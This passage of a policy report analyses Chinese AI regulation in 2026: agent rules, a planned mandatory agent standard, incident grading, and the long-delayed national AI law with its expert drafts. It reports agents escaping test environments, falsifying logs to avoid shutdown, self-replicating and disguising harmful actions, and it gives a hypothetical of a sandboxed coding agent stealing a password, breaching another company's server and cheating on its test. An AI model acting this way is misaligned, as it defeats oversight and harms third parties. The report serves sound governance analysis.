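Companies would then have a strong incentive to relabel what they already do. Because *anquan* is a broad term, a company that employs thousands of content moderators might reach a third without employing a single alignment researcher. Officials could avoid this with a narrow list of eligible work, but some research is hard to classify. Explainability research, for example, can make a model safer and also help engineers improve its performance.

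A sudden increase might also produce a lot of poor research, because only so many people can supervise it. I think this objection is weaker in China's case, because a ChinaTalk writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could not find a job in it. If the share rose over several years, and the first money went to doctoral places and junior posts, the field would have time to grow.

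The objection that the rule would hurt competitiveness is harder to answer. A company that moved a third of its research budget to safety would have less to spend on catching up with American models, and its rivals might not do the same. This is a good reason to apply the rule to every large developer at once, and it may be why Concordia AI raised it as a subject for talks between China and the United States.

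In a 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen proposed a target that does not involve budgets, a "45-degree line" on which a model's safety rises as fast as its capability. Labenz found that Chinese models were visibly below the line in 2026 and that people in the field did not much dispute this. The target has the advantage of measuring results, but regulators would need a trustworthy safety score, which is hard to obtain when models recognise tests. A spending rule for public grants would be a much easier first step, because the NSFC already decides how many projects to fund and on which subjects.

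## What rules cover AI agents and AI emergencies?

Rules on agents and emergencies matter when alignment fails and a system can act on other people's computers. In May 2026 China issued its first national policy on agents, and in June it began work on a mandatory safety standard for them. Its arrangements for AI emergencies date from 2025 and are more limited, consisting mainly of a mention in the national emergency plan and a voluntary guide to handling incidents.

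### Why regulators singled out agents

The policy defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad flight suggestion, but an agent can log in to the airline's website, choose a seat and pay before the user notices anything wrong.

Chinese regulation of agents developed quickly. In October 2025, DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* (2025) still described agent-specific rules as being at an early stage, seven months after the China-linked agent Manus impressed developers. The lawyer Zhao (2026) notes that open-source agents then spread rapidly. One of them, OpenClaw, prompted several warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

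In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) because they combine high autonomy with high permissions, meaning access to a user's accounts, files and devices. The official also cited the State Council's target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027, so regulators were writing safety provisions for a product the government was promoting.

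### The May 2026 policy

On 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes an English translation. "Opinions" are policy documents, so they seldom bind companies.

Clause 8 contains the phrase that has attracted the most attention abroad, "loss of operational control". It comes last in a list of risks, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities, so it could mean that an attacker has taken over the agent. The CAC official's answer supports a broader reading, because it attributes loss of control to the agent's own autonomy and permissions. Clause 8 calls for research on security technology and testing, and for work toward an evaluation system, but it does not define loss of operational control or set a threshold for it.

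Clause 2, in a section on development tools, calls for "developing" (发展) tools that detect abnormal behaviour and for improving the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. The clause, which the newsletter Sinocism printed in Chinese beside a translation, doesn't name anyone who must do this. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, nevertheless described it as a requirement on developers. A company that released an agent with no means of stopping it would be ignoring national policy, but clause 2 alone would give officials no basis for a fine.

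Clause 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users should keep the final power to decide and the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions, and the agent should stay within its authorisation.

Giving users the final say is sensible for payments and deleted files, but it helps little if the agent has already done something irreversible. Developers would have to decide which actions need approval first. The rule also doesn't protect other people from a malicious user, because a criminal who directs an agent to attack a hospital's network has the final say too. Clause 10 separately calls for preventing the use of agents for automated attacks and fraud.

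Clause 11 has the best chance of changing what companies do. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

| Provision | Who is to act | How binding it is |
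|---|---|---|
| Detect, intervene, block and recover | Nobody named | A development aim |
| Guard against loss of operational control | Nobody named | A research aim, with an evaluation system to explore |
| User's final say | Developers and providers, by implication | A principle without a penalty |
| Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | CAC and sector regulators | Directs officials; binds companies where other laws, rules or standards do |
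| Self-assessment for low-risk uses | Companies and platforms | Mostly voluntary |
| Mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security | Standards bodies | Binding once issued |
| Credit ratings for agent companies | Industry organisations | Voluntary |

The division by sector leaves out the agents that most worry frontier-risk researchers. As in ethics review, a coding agent could be classed as an office tool and regulated more lightly, even if it could break into a power company's network. Recalling an agent would not remove copies that users had already downloaded.

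Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think Western scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. These controls are useful, but the escapes of summer 2026 weaken the argument. An agent with limited permissions can still escape if it finds a flaw in the barrier around it, and it can gain an administrator's permissions by obtaining their password.

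### The mandatory standard and the guidance around it

A mandatory standard could turn some of these aims into duties. On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China approved a project to draft the standard, officially titled in English "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Most of the 29 standards in the batch cover farm and woodworking machinery. The drafters of the agent standard have 18 months, the longest period in the batch, which would take them to about the end of 2027.

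The CAC is in charge and has delegated the work to TC260. The notice names three drafting organisations: the state telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and the national computer emergency team. It also requires an English version, presumably because foreign companies would have to comply.

The notice sets a title and a timetable but no technical requirements. The best clue to the content is a 90-page report on agent safety that TC260 published in spring 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the report identifies 11 threats across agents' perception, planning, memory and action. Most are practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the proposed countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in the system. The report also proposes eight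 further standards, six of them for the next year or two, and puts a basic security framework first among the six.

If the mandatory standard includes an intervention mechanism, its usefulness will depend largely on how testers check it. Researchers at China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications put ten frontier models into dilemmas in which an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. A demonstration with a cooperative agent would reveal little about whether the mechanism works on agents like these.

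The word "application" in the standard's title may also limit its scope. A standard for agents in use might not cover agents that a laboratory is still training or testing, and several of the known escapes happened at that stage. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that a mandatory standard would extend Chinese AI rules beyond content and training data to systems that act autonomously. That would be a real change even if the standard covered only released products.

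Meanwhile, companies have a growing pile of guidance:

| Document | Date and stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185-2026, in seven parts | Announced 26 June 2026 | How agents identify themselves, find each other, interact and call tools |
| TC260 guide to deployment and use | Issued 1 July 2026 | Assessing, deploying, operating and retiring agents |
| TC260 guide to interaction security | Draft; comment from 29 July to 12 August 2026 | Security between agents, and between agents and outside tools |
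| Appendix 2 of the AI Safety Governance Framework | Published September 2026 | Managing the risks of agents |

"GB/Z" marks a guiding technical document, which is not mandatory. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that officials plan to make the identity codes in this series mandatory after trials. Every agent operating in China might then need a code. The code would help investigators identify who launched an agent that caused damage, as long as the agent was still using it. An agent that had escaped with someone else's credentials would be much harder to trace.

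The July guide on deployment and use is for organisations and individuals who run agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* and Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). It places much of the practical work on customers, who usually know less about a model's behaviour than its developer does.

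Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", is the longest of the three appendices in TC260's 2026 framework. It fills nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the appendix on grading. The framework's main text divides the risks specific to agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the user gives it too much access.
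- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands the user's intention, strays from the planned path, or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tools:** attackers take over or poison the tools an agent calls, or contaminate the answers it receives from them.
- **Memory:** the agent remembers things wrongly or keeps what it should have deleted, or attackers contaminate or steal its memory.

Apart from reasoning and planning, these four groups of agent risks mostly concern attackers and careless configuration. TC260 lists deception and refusal to shut down separately, as risks of the underlying model. A company that managed only the agent risks could protect its agent well against outsiders but be unprepared for an agent that worked against the company. The appendix, like the rest of the framework, has no legal force.

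### AI in China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing alone does not show how severe an AI incident officials expect, or whether they think one could cause mass casualties, because a national plan has to cover many kinds of emergency. The word for "security", *anquan*, is also broad, so officials may have had in mind a runaway agent, a huge data leak or a wave of false news.

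TC260's guide to AI incidents, released on 22 September 2025, is more practical for companies. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, such as hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overwhelming a service with traffic.

The company grades an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. There are four levels:

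| Level | Example in the guide, as AI Safety in China reports it |
|---|---|
| 1, especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2, major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3, significant | None reported |
| 4, general | None reported |

The guide has no category for loss of control and does not mention biological or chemical misuse. It closely follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, which makes it easy for companies to adopt but limits it to problems that security teams already know.

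On 6 November 2026, the NPC Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law, but it is not established whether the change concerns AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that lawmakers amended 15 laws in a single decision, but does not describe the change to this one. The report's only AI item is a separate vote to ratify the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization. A decision amending 15 laws seems unlikely to create a substantial new regime for AI emergencies, though it could mention them briefly.

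### An agent leaves its test environment

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is testing a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent finds a configuration error that lets it reach the internet. It then uses a password it has found to enter another company's server and copies the answers to its test.

The first step is detection, and TC260's guide recommends real-time monitoring of a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and network traffic, with automatic alerts. An alert on outgoing traffic could catch this agent within seconds. But the guide is mainly for companies that provide AI services, so the laboratory may watch its public chatbot more closely than its test machines. The agent may also mislead the engineers by altering the logs. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents tend to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguise their actions as legitimate. The other company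 might well notice the intrusion before the laboratory does.

The laboratory then has to classify the incident. "Cyberattack" is the closest category, but its examples involve attacks on an AI system, and here the AI system is the attacker. A security team could use this category anyway, but it might then waste time looking for an outside hacker before suspecting its own agent.

The incident is harder to grade. The agent has disrupted no important service, cost little money and done no visible harm to the public, so the incident would probably be level 4, or level 3 if the server held valuable data. If the same agent had entered a power company's control system, the incident might be level 1 or 2. The guide grades incidents by damage, which is reasonable for deciding how many responders to call out. But near misses then get a low grade, even though an agent that breaks out without doing much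 damage may be the best available warning of a more serious incident.

The grade affects reporting because the guide tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. Companies also have a legal duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents. If the laboratory decides that its incident is minor, it might tell only the company whose server the agent entered, or nobody. A rule requiring companies to report every escape from a test environment, whatever the damage, would solve this problem and be fairly easy to write.

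For the response, the guide lists suspending the service and retraining the model, but the engineers more urgently need to cut the agent's connection, cancel the stolen password, warn the other company and check whether the agent has copied itself elsewhere. That check is necessary because Shanghai AI Laboratory found a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication in more than half of 21 models it tested, in scenarios where copying itself could help a model handle heavy demand or avoid losing resources.

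Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects an agent's failures as it works, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. Its success rates for detecting and repairing failures were both above 90%. But AIR relies on the agent to repair the damage with its own tools, so it suits an agent that has made a mistake much better than one that is trying to evade its operators.

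Afterwards, the guide calls for an audit, updated plans and shared lessons. Because the guide is voluntary, the laboratory could withhold embarrassing details. The May 2026 policy proposes sharing information and early warnings about weaknesses in agents' supply chains, but officials have so far committed only to exploring the idea. Such sharing might alert others to a flawed sandbox program.

### Could emergency law already require safety policies?

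In a 2025 paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, James Zhang and co-authors argued that China doesn't need a new law to make developers plan for such events. They proposed that regulators require every frontier developer to publish a safety policy committing it to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to take stated precautions if the tests find them. California, New York and the European Union already have similar rules.

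The argument starts from Xi Jinping's calls for early warning and emergency response, and the inclusion of AI incidents in the national emergency plan. Chinese emergency law also covers prevention and preparation, so the authorities don't have to wait for a disaster before acting. Writing a safety policy and running some biological and cyber tests would be less of a burden than the tests companies already run for filing.

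The last point is persuasive about the CAC's capacity. The CAC runs the filing system, so it could certainly collect safety policies from a few dozen developers, though it would need new experts to judge them. Its legal authority is a separate question. A policy on hacking risks would fit fairly well under the network and data laws behind the CAC's content tests, but one on pathogens would fit much less well.

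The Emergency Response Law could plausibly provide the legal basis for a ministry rule on written safety policies. It covers sudden events that may cause serious harm to society, and an AI-assisted epidemic or blackout would qualify by its effects, whatever caused it. The law also obliges organisations in general to maintain safety management systems, deal with hazards and report possible emergencies to the authorities as the rules require. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry rule must have grounds in higher law, and the CAC or another ministry could present its rule as a way of carrying out these duties.

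Requiring developers to publish their policies is harder to justify, because a duty to manage hazards and inform the government does not obviously include a duty to inform the public. Chinese companies could fairly argue that a ministry had added a new obligation. Regulators could more safely require developers to submit their policies confidentially, but this would lose one of the main benefits of the proposal, because outside researchers could not compare the policies or notice when a company broke its own.

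A rule that forced a developer to hold back a model would need even firmer grounds. The strongest emergency powers are for a particular emergency that is happening or imminent, so they are a poor basis for a permanent condition on every release. Legal scholars have separately proposed letting the State Council suspend AI development.

The State Council could remove much of the doubt without waiting for the legislature, since its decisions can give a ministry grounds to impose new obligations. A short decision requiring safety policies from developers of the most capable models would therefore be much safer legally than a CAC rule based on the emergency law alone. The decision could also require each policy to cover testing itself, including which signs of an escape would make the laboratory stop and whom it would have to call.

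## Why does China not yet have a national AI law?

The Chinese government announced in 2023 that it would draft an AI law. By early December 2026 it had published no draft and had not named a ministry to write one. Officials have promised faster work several times since May 2026 but have never given a date. Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a single law yet, and the government doesn't want to burden an industry that it expects to bring growth and influence abroad. It has usually responded to dangers it considered pressing with narrower measures.

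### The official record

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), which discusses an early expert draft. Its 2024 legislative plan again listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the National People's Congress (NPC). The 2025 plans mentioned only legislation on the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI, which could mean one law, several laws, or amendments to existing ones. By the end of that year, AI Safety in China interpreted the vaguer wording as a sign that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent.

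| Date | Body | What it did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council | Announced an AI law |
| 2024 | State Council | Named a draft AI law again |
| 2025 | State Council and NPC Standing Committee | Legislation on AI's healthy development, with no law named |
| January 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law took effect |
| March 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | More "legislative research" on AI |
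| May 2026 | State Council | Faster comprehensive legislation |
| May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting, with deliberation "as circumstances allow" |
| July 2026 | Planning commission (NDRC) | Faster progress on "the AI Law" |
| November 2026 | NDRC | Faster "basic, comprehensive" legislation |

Only the January 2026 entry changed the law. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. It is in a chapter on state support for cybersecurity. AI Safety in China concluded that the article creates no new duties for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted hacking.

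Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was more positive, telling Legal Daily that the amendment provides a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Both views can be right, because a ministry could now cite Article 20 as grounds for a rule on monitoring AI risks, but the article would be a weak basis for making a company hold back a model.

In its annual work report in March 2026, China's legislature promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to etnet's *全國人大：今年將加強人工智能等領域立法研究* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that legislating on AI was difficult for the whole world and required a balance between regulating the technology and safeguarding it.

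### What the plans of May 2026 promise

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their annual plans on 11 May 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) divides its work into three groups:

- 15 bills whose consideration continues from earlier;
- 19 bills due for a first reading in 2026;
- preparatory projects, made up of 22 named laws and four broad fields: taxation, agriculture, online violence and AI's healthy development.

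AI is the last item in the last group. "Relevant parties" are to carry out research and drafting, and the committee will then arrange deliberation as circumstances allow (视情安排审议). No one has to finish a draft by a set date, and the committee can choose not to schedule deliberation if it judges that circumstances don't allow it.

The State Council's plan sounds firmer, but none of the bills it lists is an AI law. Its preface promises that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", in the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan lists 14 bills that the government intends to send to the legislature, each with its drafting body, and 28 more in preparation. The CAC's named task in the plan is to work with the industry and police ministries to revise an older regulation on internet information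 services.

The list of 14 seems to be a better guide to which bills will advance than either the preface or the Standing Committee's groups. The Standing Committee's plan included an amendment to the Lawyers Law only as a preparatory project, and didn't include an amendment to the National Defence Mobilisation Law at all. Both were on the State Council's list with a named drafter, and Xinhua reported that both were on the Standing Committee's agenda by August. So a bill can advance from the preparatory group, or without being in the Standing Committee's plan, but both of these bills had a ministry's backing.

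Under its plan, the Standing Committee can also add bills that carry out decisions of the Party leadership, including decisions on national security and new industries. AI falls under both, so the plan would allow the Committee to add an AI law if Xi Jinping decided he wanted one quickly.

### From a draft to a vote

A government bill on AI would go through roughly these steps:

1. One or more ministries write a draft and consult the others.
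2. The Ministry of Justice reviews it, and the State Council approves it as a bill.
3. The Council of Chairpersons, which arranges the Standing Committee's business, puts it on the agenda of a session.
4. The Standing Committee holds a first reading and normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment.
5. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text for a second and usually a third reading.
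6. The Standing Committee votes. A majority of all its members must approve the law, and the president then promulgates it.

Throughout, the legislature has to refer major questions to the Party leadership.

The later steps can go quickly. The National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, submitted a bill against cross-border corruption to the Standing Committee's session of 25–28 August 2026. The public could comment from 28 August to 26 September, according to Mondaq's *China Issues Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026), and the Committee passed the law at its November session. The process took about ten weeks, with two readings instead of three. An AI bill would probably attract more argument, but the first two steps have taken up all three years since 2023.

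The Standing Committee's plan mentions online violence and AI in the same sentence, with the same weak commitment to both. Even so, on 29 July the CAC published a draft law against cyberbullying, including abuse that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Cyberbullying is a narrower subject than AI and clearly falls within the CAC's existing work. An AI law would have to divide power between the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the NDRC, which all have some claim to the field. This may explain much of the delay, though none of these bodies has said so publicly.

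### The position in December 2026

Officials used stronger language in the second half of the year. TMTPost reported that on 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up progress on the AI Law (人工智能法), a name that the plans had dropped. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation that would form the main structure of an AI legal system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

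Wang indicated what the new rules might contain. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* describes safety standards covering a model's whole life, regular reviews to remove outdated provisions, transition periods for companies, and regulatory sandboxes in different industries, where companies may experiment under supervision. Wang also said that developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The Korean broadcaster SBS cited Bloomberg's interpretation that the plans reflect worry about AI escaping control or assisting cyberattacks. A legal duty to disclose incidents publicly would be a real change for Chinese laboratories, but Wang did not link it to the AI law, and the government could issue standards and ethics guidelines without one.

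According to Xinhua, neither the August nor the November agenda of the Standing Committee included an AI law. The December agenda would not normally be public yet. In 2025, the chairpersons settled the December agenda on 15 December, a week before the session opened, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules session for December* (2025).

A draft may exist even though none is public, since the corruption bill also became public only at the end of its first reading. A first reading in late December 2026 is therefore possible but would be surprising. Even if the AI bill then moved as fast as the corruption law did, it could not pass before about March 2027.

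### One law or many?

Zhi Zhenfeng wants China to make separate rules first and a single law once conditions are ripe. He gave Legal Daily three reasons. Small, quick rules have dealt with real problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition. AI is so varied that a general law might consist of empty principles, while rules for each field can be precise. Court cases can supply experience for a later law, as can the local pilot programmes he favours.

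Zhou Hui, Zhi's colleague and the leader of one of the two main expert drafts, thinks the law is urgent. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, he described the current system as a fragmented mix of lofty principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations, with poor coordination and unclear authority. He rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. He argued that a law would help China shape global rules, and he wanted it to restrain companies and public bodies from using AI to expand their power. He has even proposed a power to suspend dangerous AI work. But he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers had not agreed on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

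Zhi's first reason is convincing for the problems he has in mind. If a deepfake app causes harm, regulators can see the damage, write a rule and correct it later. This works much less well for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first clear case of harm might be an epidemic.

His point about precision is similarly limited, because more sector rules would not make clear who supervises a general-purpose model. Lawmakers can learn from local experiments only about duties that localities actually impose, and few of those duties concern frontier models.

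Zhi also argued that legislators should understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work in practice before they pass a single law. They can learn the last two, but they may never be able to predict how AI will develop, given that the hacking ability of Z.ai's own model surprised the company in 2026. Waiting for that understanding could delay a law indefinitely.

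A better argument for patience is that national laws are hard to update. China passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and did not amend it until October 2025. An AI law written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots and been of little use for regulating agents. A law could avoid some of this problem by leaving technical thresholds to regulations, but much of its effect would then depend on ministries writing those regulations.

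Zhou is right to complain about weak authority over frontier risk, but the complaint is less convincing elsewhere. Companies follow the CAC's filing rules, despite the rules' low legal rank, because parent laws back them. A rule to stop a laboratory from training or releasing a dangerous model would need a firmer legal basis than ministries now have. A comprehensive law could provide that basis, but so could a State Council regulation or a narrower law on frontier models.

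Zhi and Zhou disagree less than their slogans suggest. In the English version of the interview in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi wants the rules on filing, transparency and safety assessment raised "to higher-level legislation" when appropriate, which would fix part of what Zhou complains about. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested in the same interview that a law should concentrate on a framework that sets out which values everyone in the industry must consider, and who decides which questions by what procedure. Such a law would be short and would not need to anticipate every use of AI, which answers Zhi's worry about a law that tries to cover everything.

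A single law might also reduce paperwork for companies that now deal with separate rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Zhou, Zhang Linghan and other experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, called for simpler and more consistent rules, perhaps through a consolidated AI law, as AI Safety in China reported.

So far the government has avoided choosing between comprehensive AI legislation and separate laws. The State Council's plan promises both in the same passage, with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Work on separate rules has moved faster. etnet reported that the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data for AI in late November 2026. Under the draft, companies that took reasonable and necessary precautions against unlawful output could cite them to reduce or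 avoid legal liability. Zhi had named both data and liability as gaps to fill first, and each gap that officials fill with separate rules leaves a little less for a general law to cover.

### The pull of development

The official phrase for the project, "healthy development", indicates that officials want a law that supports AI's growth. In May 2026, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, presented AI legislation as a priority. He paired it with laws on the low-altitude economy (drones and similar aircraft) and described both as support for technological innovation (Global Times, 2026). Jiang Yi made his promise in July at the end of a statement about Chinese open models with more than a trillion parameters and over 10 billion downloads worldwide. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

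The 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest example of this priority changing a legal text. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required AI output to be true and accurate and companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. If a model produced banned content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The draft also set its own fines. Companies and scholars objected, partly because no language model could meet the accuracy requirement.

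The final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it dropped the three-month deadline and the separate fines. It also exempted developers that offer nothing to the public. Relaxing the accuracy rule was sensible because the original was impossible to follow. Exempting internal models has done more harm to frontier safety. The *Science* article said that this exemption and the freedom to release open models make China a good place to innovate, but it also recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of extreme risks from misuse.

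Open-weight models give the government another reason to hesitate. Jamestown Foundation analysts argue that these models widen the market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organization is supposed to help poorer countries catch up, and free Chinese models make that offer much more attractive. The research firm Trivium China (2026) thinks the models' popularity gives Beijing a once-in-a-generation chance to build the world's AI on Chinese technology, especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

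Chinese companies also have a strong model to give away. According to AKE's *China* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the largest open-weight system yet, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several broad benchmarks. A law that made release depend on a safety test might have delayed K3's release, perhaps past the Shanghai conference where Xi was about to praise open source.

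### Open weights, export controls and the limits Beijing accepts

The government's support for openness may have limits. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" in Xi's speech goes back to the 2017 AI plan, so Xi was not using it to judge today's models. He thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness with security. Trivium China noted that Xi also called for new laws and risk monitoring in the speech, and thought stronger controls on releasing open models might follow.

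The export controls are the best evidence so far of where officials would draw a line. In June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce began private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about both closed and open models. The NDRC also took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that officials also considered making the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

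The talks led the commerce and science ministries to propose export bans and licences in October. If publishing weights online counts as exporting them, another model of Kimi K3's size would need a licence, because K3 exceeds the proposed threshold of two trillion parameters. Even so, Wang Ruomeng said in November that the government would keep encouraging open AI until 2030.

Safety was probably not the only motive for the talks. They began in the same month that the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, and a government might also control exports to stop rivals from copying its technology. But trade protection alone does not easily explain a ban on exporting AI that escapes test environments.

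The ministries produced a draft about four months after the first talks, while the AI law still has no draft after three years. The ministries' task was much easier because Chinese trade law already lets them ban or license exports of listed technologies, so they needed no new law and could leave the rules for domestic use untouched. They could also change the list later if a threshold proved wrong, whereas a national law is much harder to amend.

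However, their draft weakens one argument for waiting, because officials who can define a dangerous model well enough to stop it at the border could use much the same definition at home. They lack a law that gives a regulator the power to act on that definition domestically.

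## What do the expert drafts of an AI law say about frontier risk?

Chinese legal scholars have written their own versions of the AI law that the government has promised since 2023, and some of these drafts would give a regulator power over dangerous models in China. The Model Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), would require developers to get a permit before starting research on AI that appears on a high-risk list. A draft led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law would require developers of general AI to align it with human values, but would exempt free open-source AI from the law entirely. The newest draft, from Zhejiang University, seems to focus more on users' rights and companies' paperwork than on severe harm.

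### Who wrote the drafts, and which officials have seen them

Zhou Hui of CASS leads the Model Law. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, and Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records an update that September. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 in 2025.

The government funds the research project behind the Model Law, according to the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China’s expert draft AI law*. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Version 3.0 names 30 drafters, including Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who wrote a commentary on TC260's framework.

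Seven authors published Zhang's draft in March 2024. Six are law professors at different universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at CAICT. Global Times noted that Zhang was one of two Chinese members of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

Her draft has the best-documented contact with lawmakers. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that officials from the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission, the CAC, the foreign ministry and the science ministry attended a meeting where it was discussed, soon after its publication. The commission's presence matters most because it does much of the legislature's detailed work on bills, but attending the meeting didn't commit any of the officials to the draft.

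The two groups overlap with each other and with the government. Zhang, Zhou and several of Zhang's co-drafters took part in a 2024 roundtable, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, in a Beihang University journal. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

### The Model Law's permits

The Model Law centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services. Anyone who wants to research, develop or provide something on the list needs a permit from a new National AI Office. For anything else, the provider only has to file within ten working days after launch. The articles cited here are from version 1.0, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).

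Because the permit comes before research, the Model Law would reach models that a laboratory never releases. The CAC's 2023 measures don't, and this is probably the draft's most important difference from current law. To get a permit, an applicant must show that it has:

- specialists in safety and human supervision;
- technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable;
- an ethics review system;
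- emergency plans suited to the risks.

The person in charge must also be a Chinese citizen. If technical improvements or new uses change the risks, the developer has to apply again.

That last rule would partly solve the timing problem that weakens ethics review. A laboratory whose coding model unexpectedly became good at hacking would have to go back to the regulator, though this depends on the laboratory noticing the change and disclosing it.

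The draft leaves officials to compile the list. Under Article 23, they would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and used it. These criteria fit stolen or misused models fairly well but fit loss of control badly, since an agent that escapes its test environment on its own has not been attacked or stolen. Officials could still list such agents, but the criteria wouldn't prompt them to. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina, also found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high-risk and how the list would relate to ethics review.

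Article 43 gives developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, extra duties whether or not the models are on the list. They must manage security risks, stop serving customers who seriously break the law, publish a social responsibility report every year, and set up an independent body to supervise development. This body could be valuable because most of its members would be outsiders, while ethics committees need only a few outside members. But the draft doesn't give it the power to stop a project. The draft also doesn't define a foundation model, so a small start-up might face the same duties as Alibaba.

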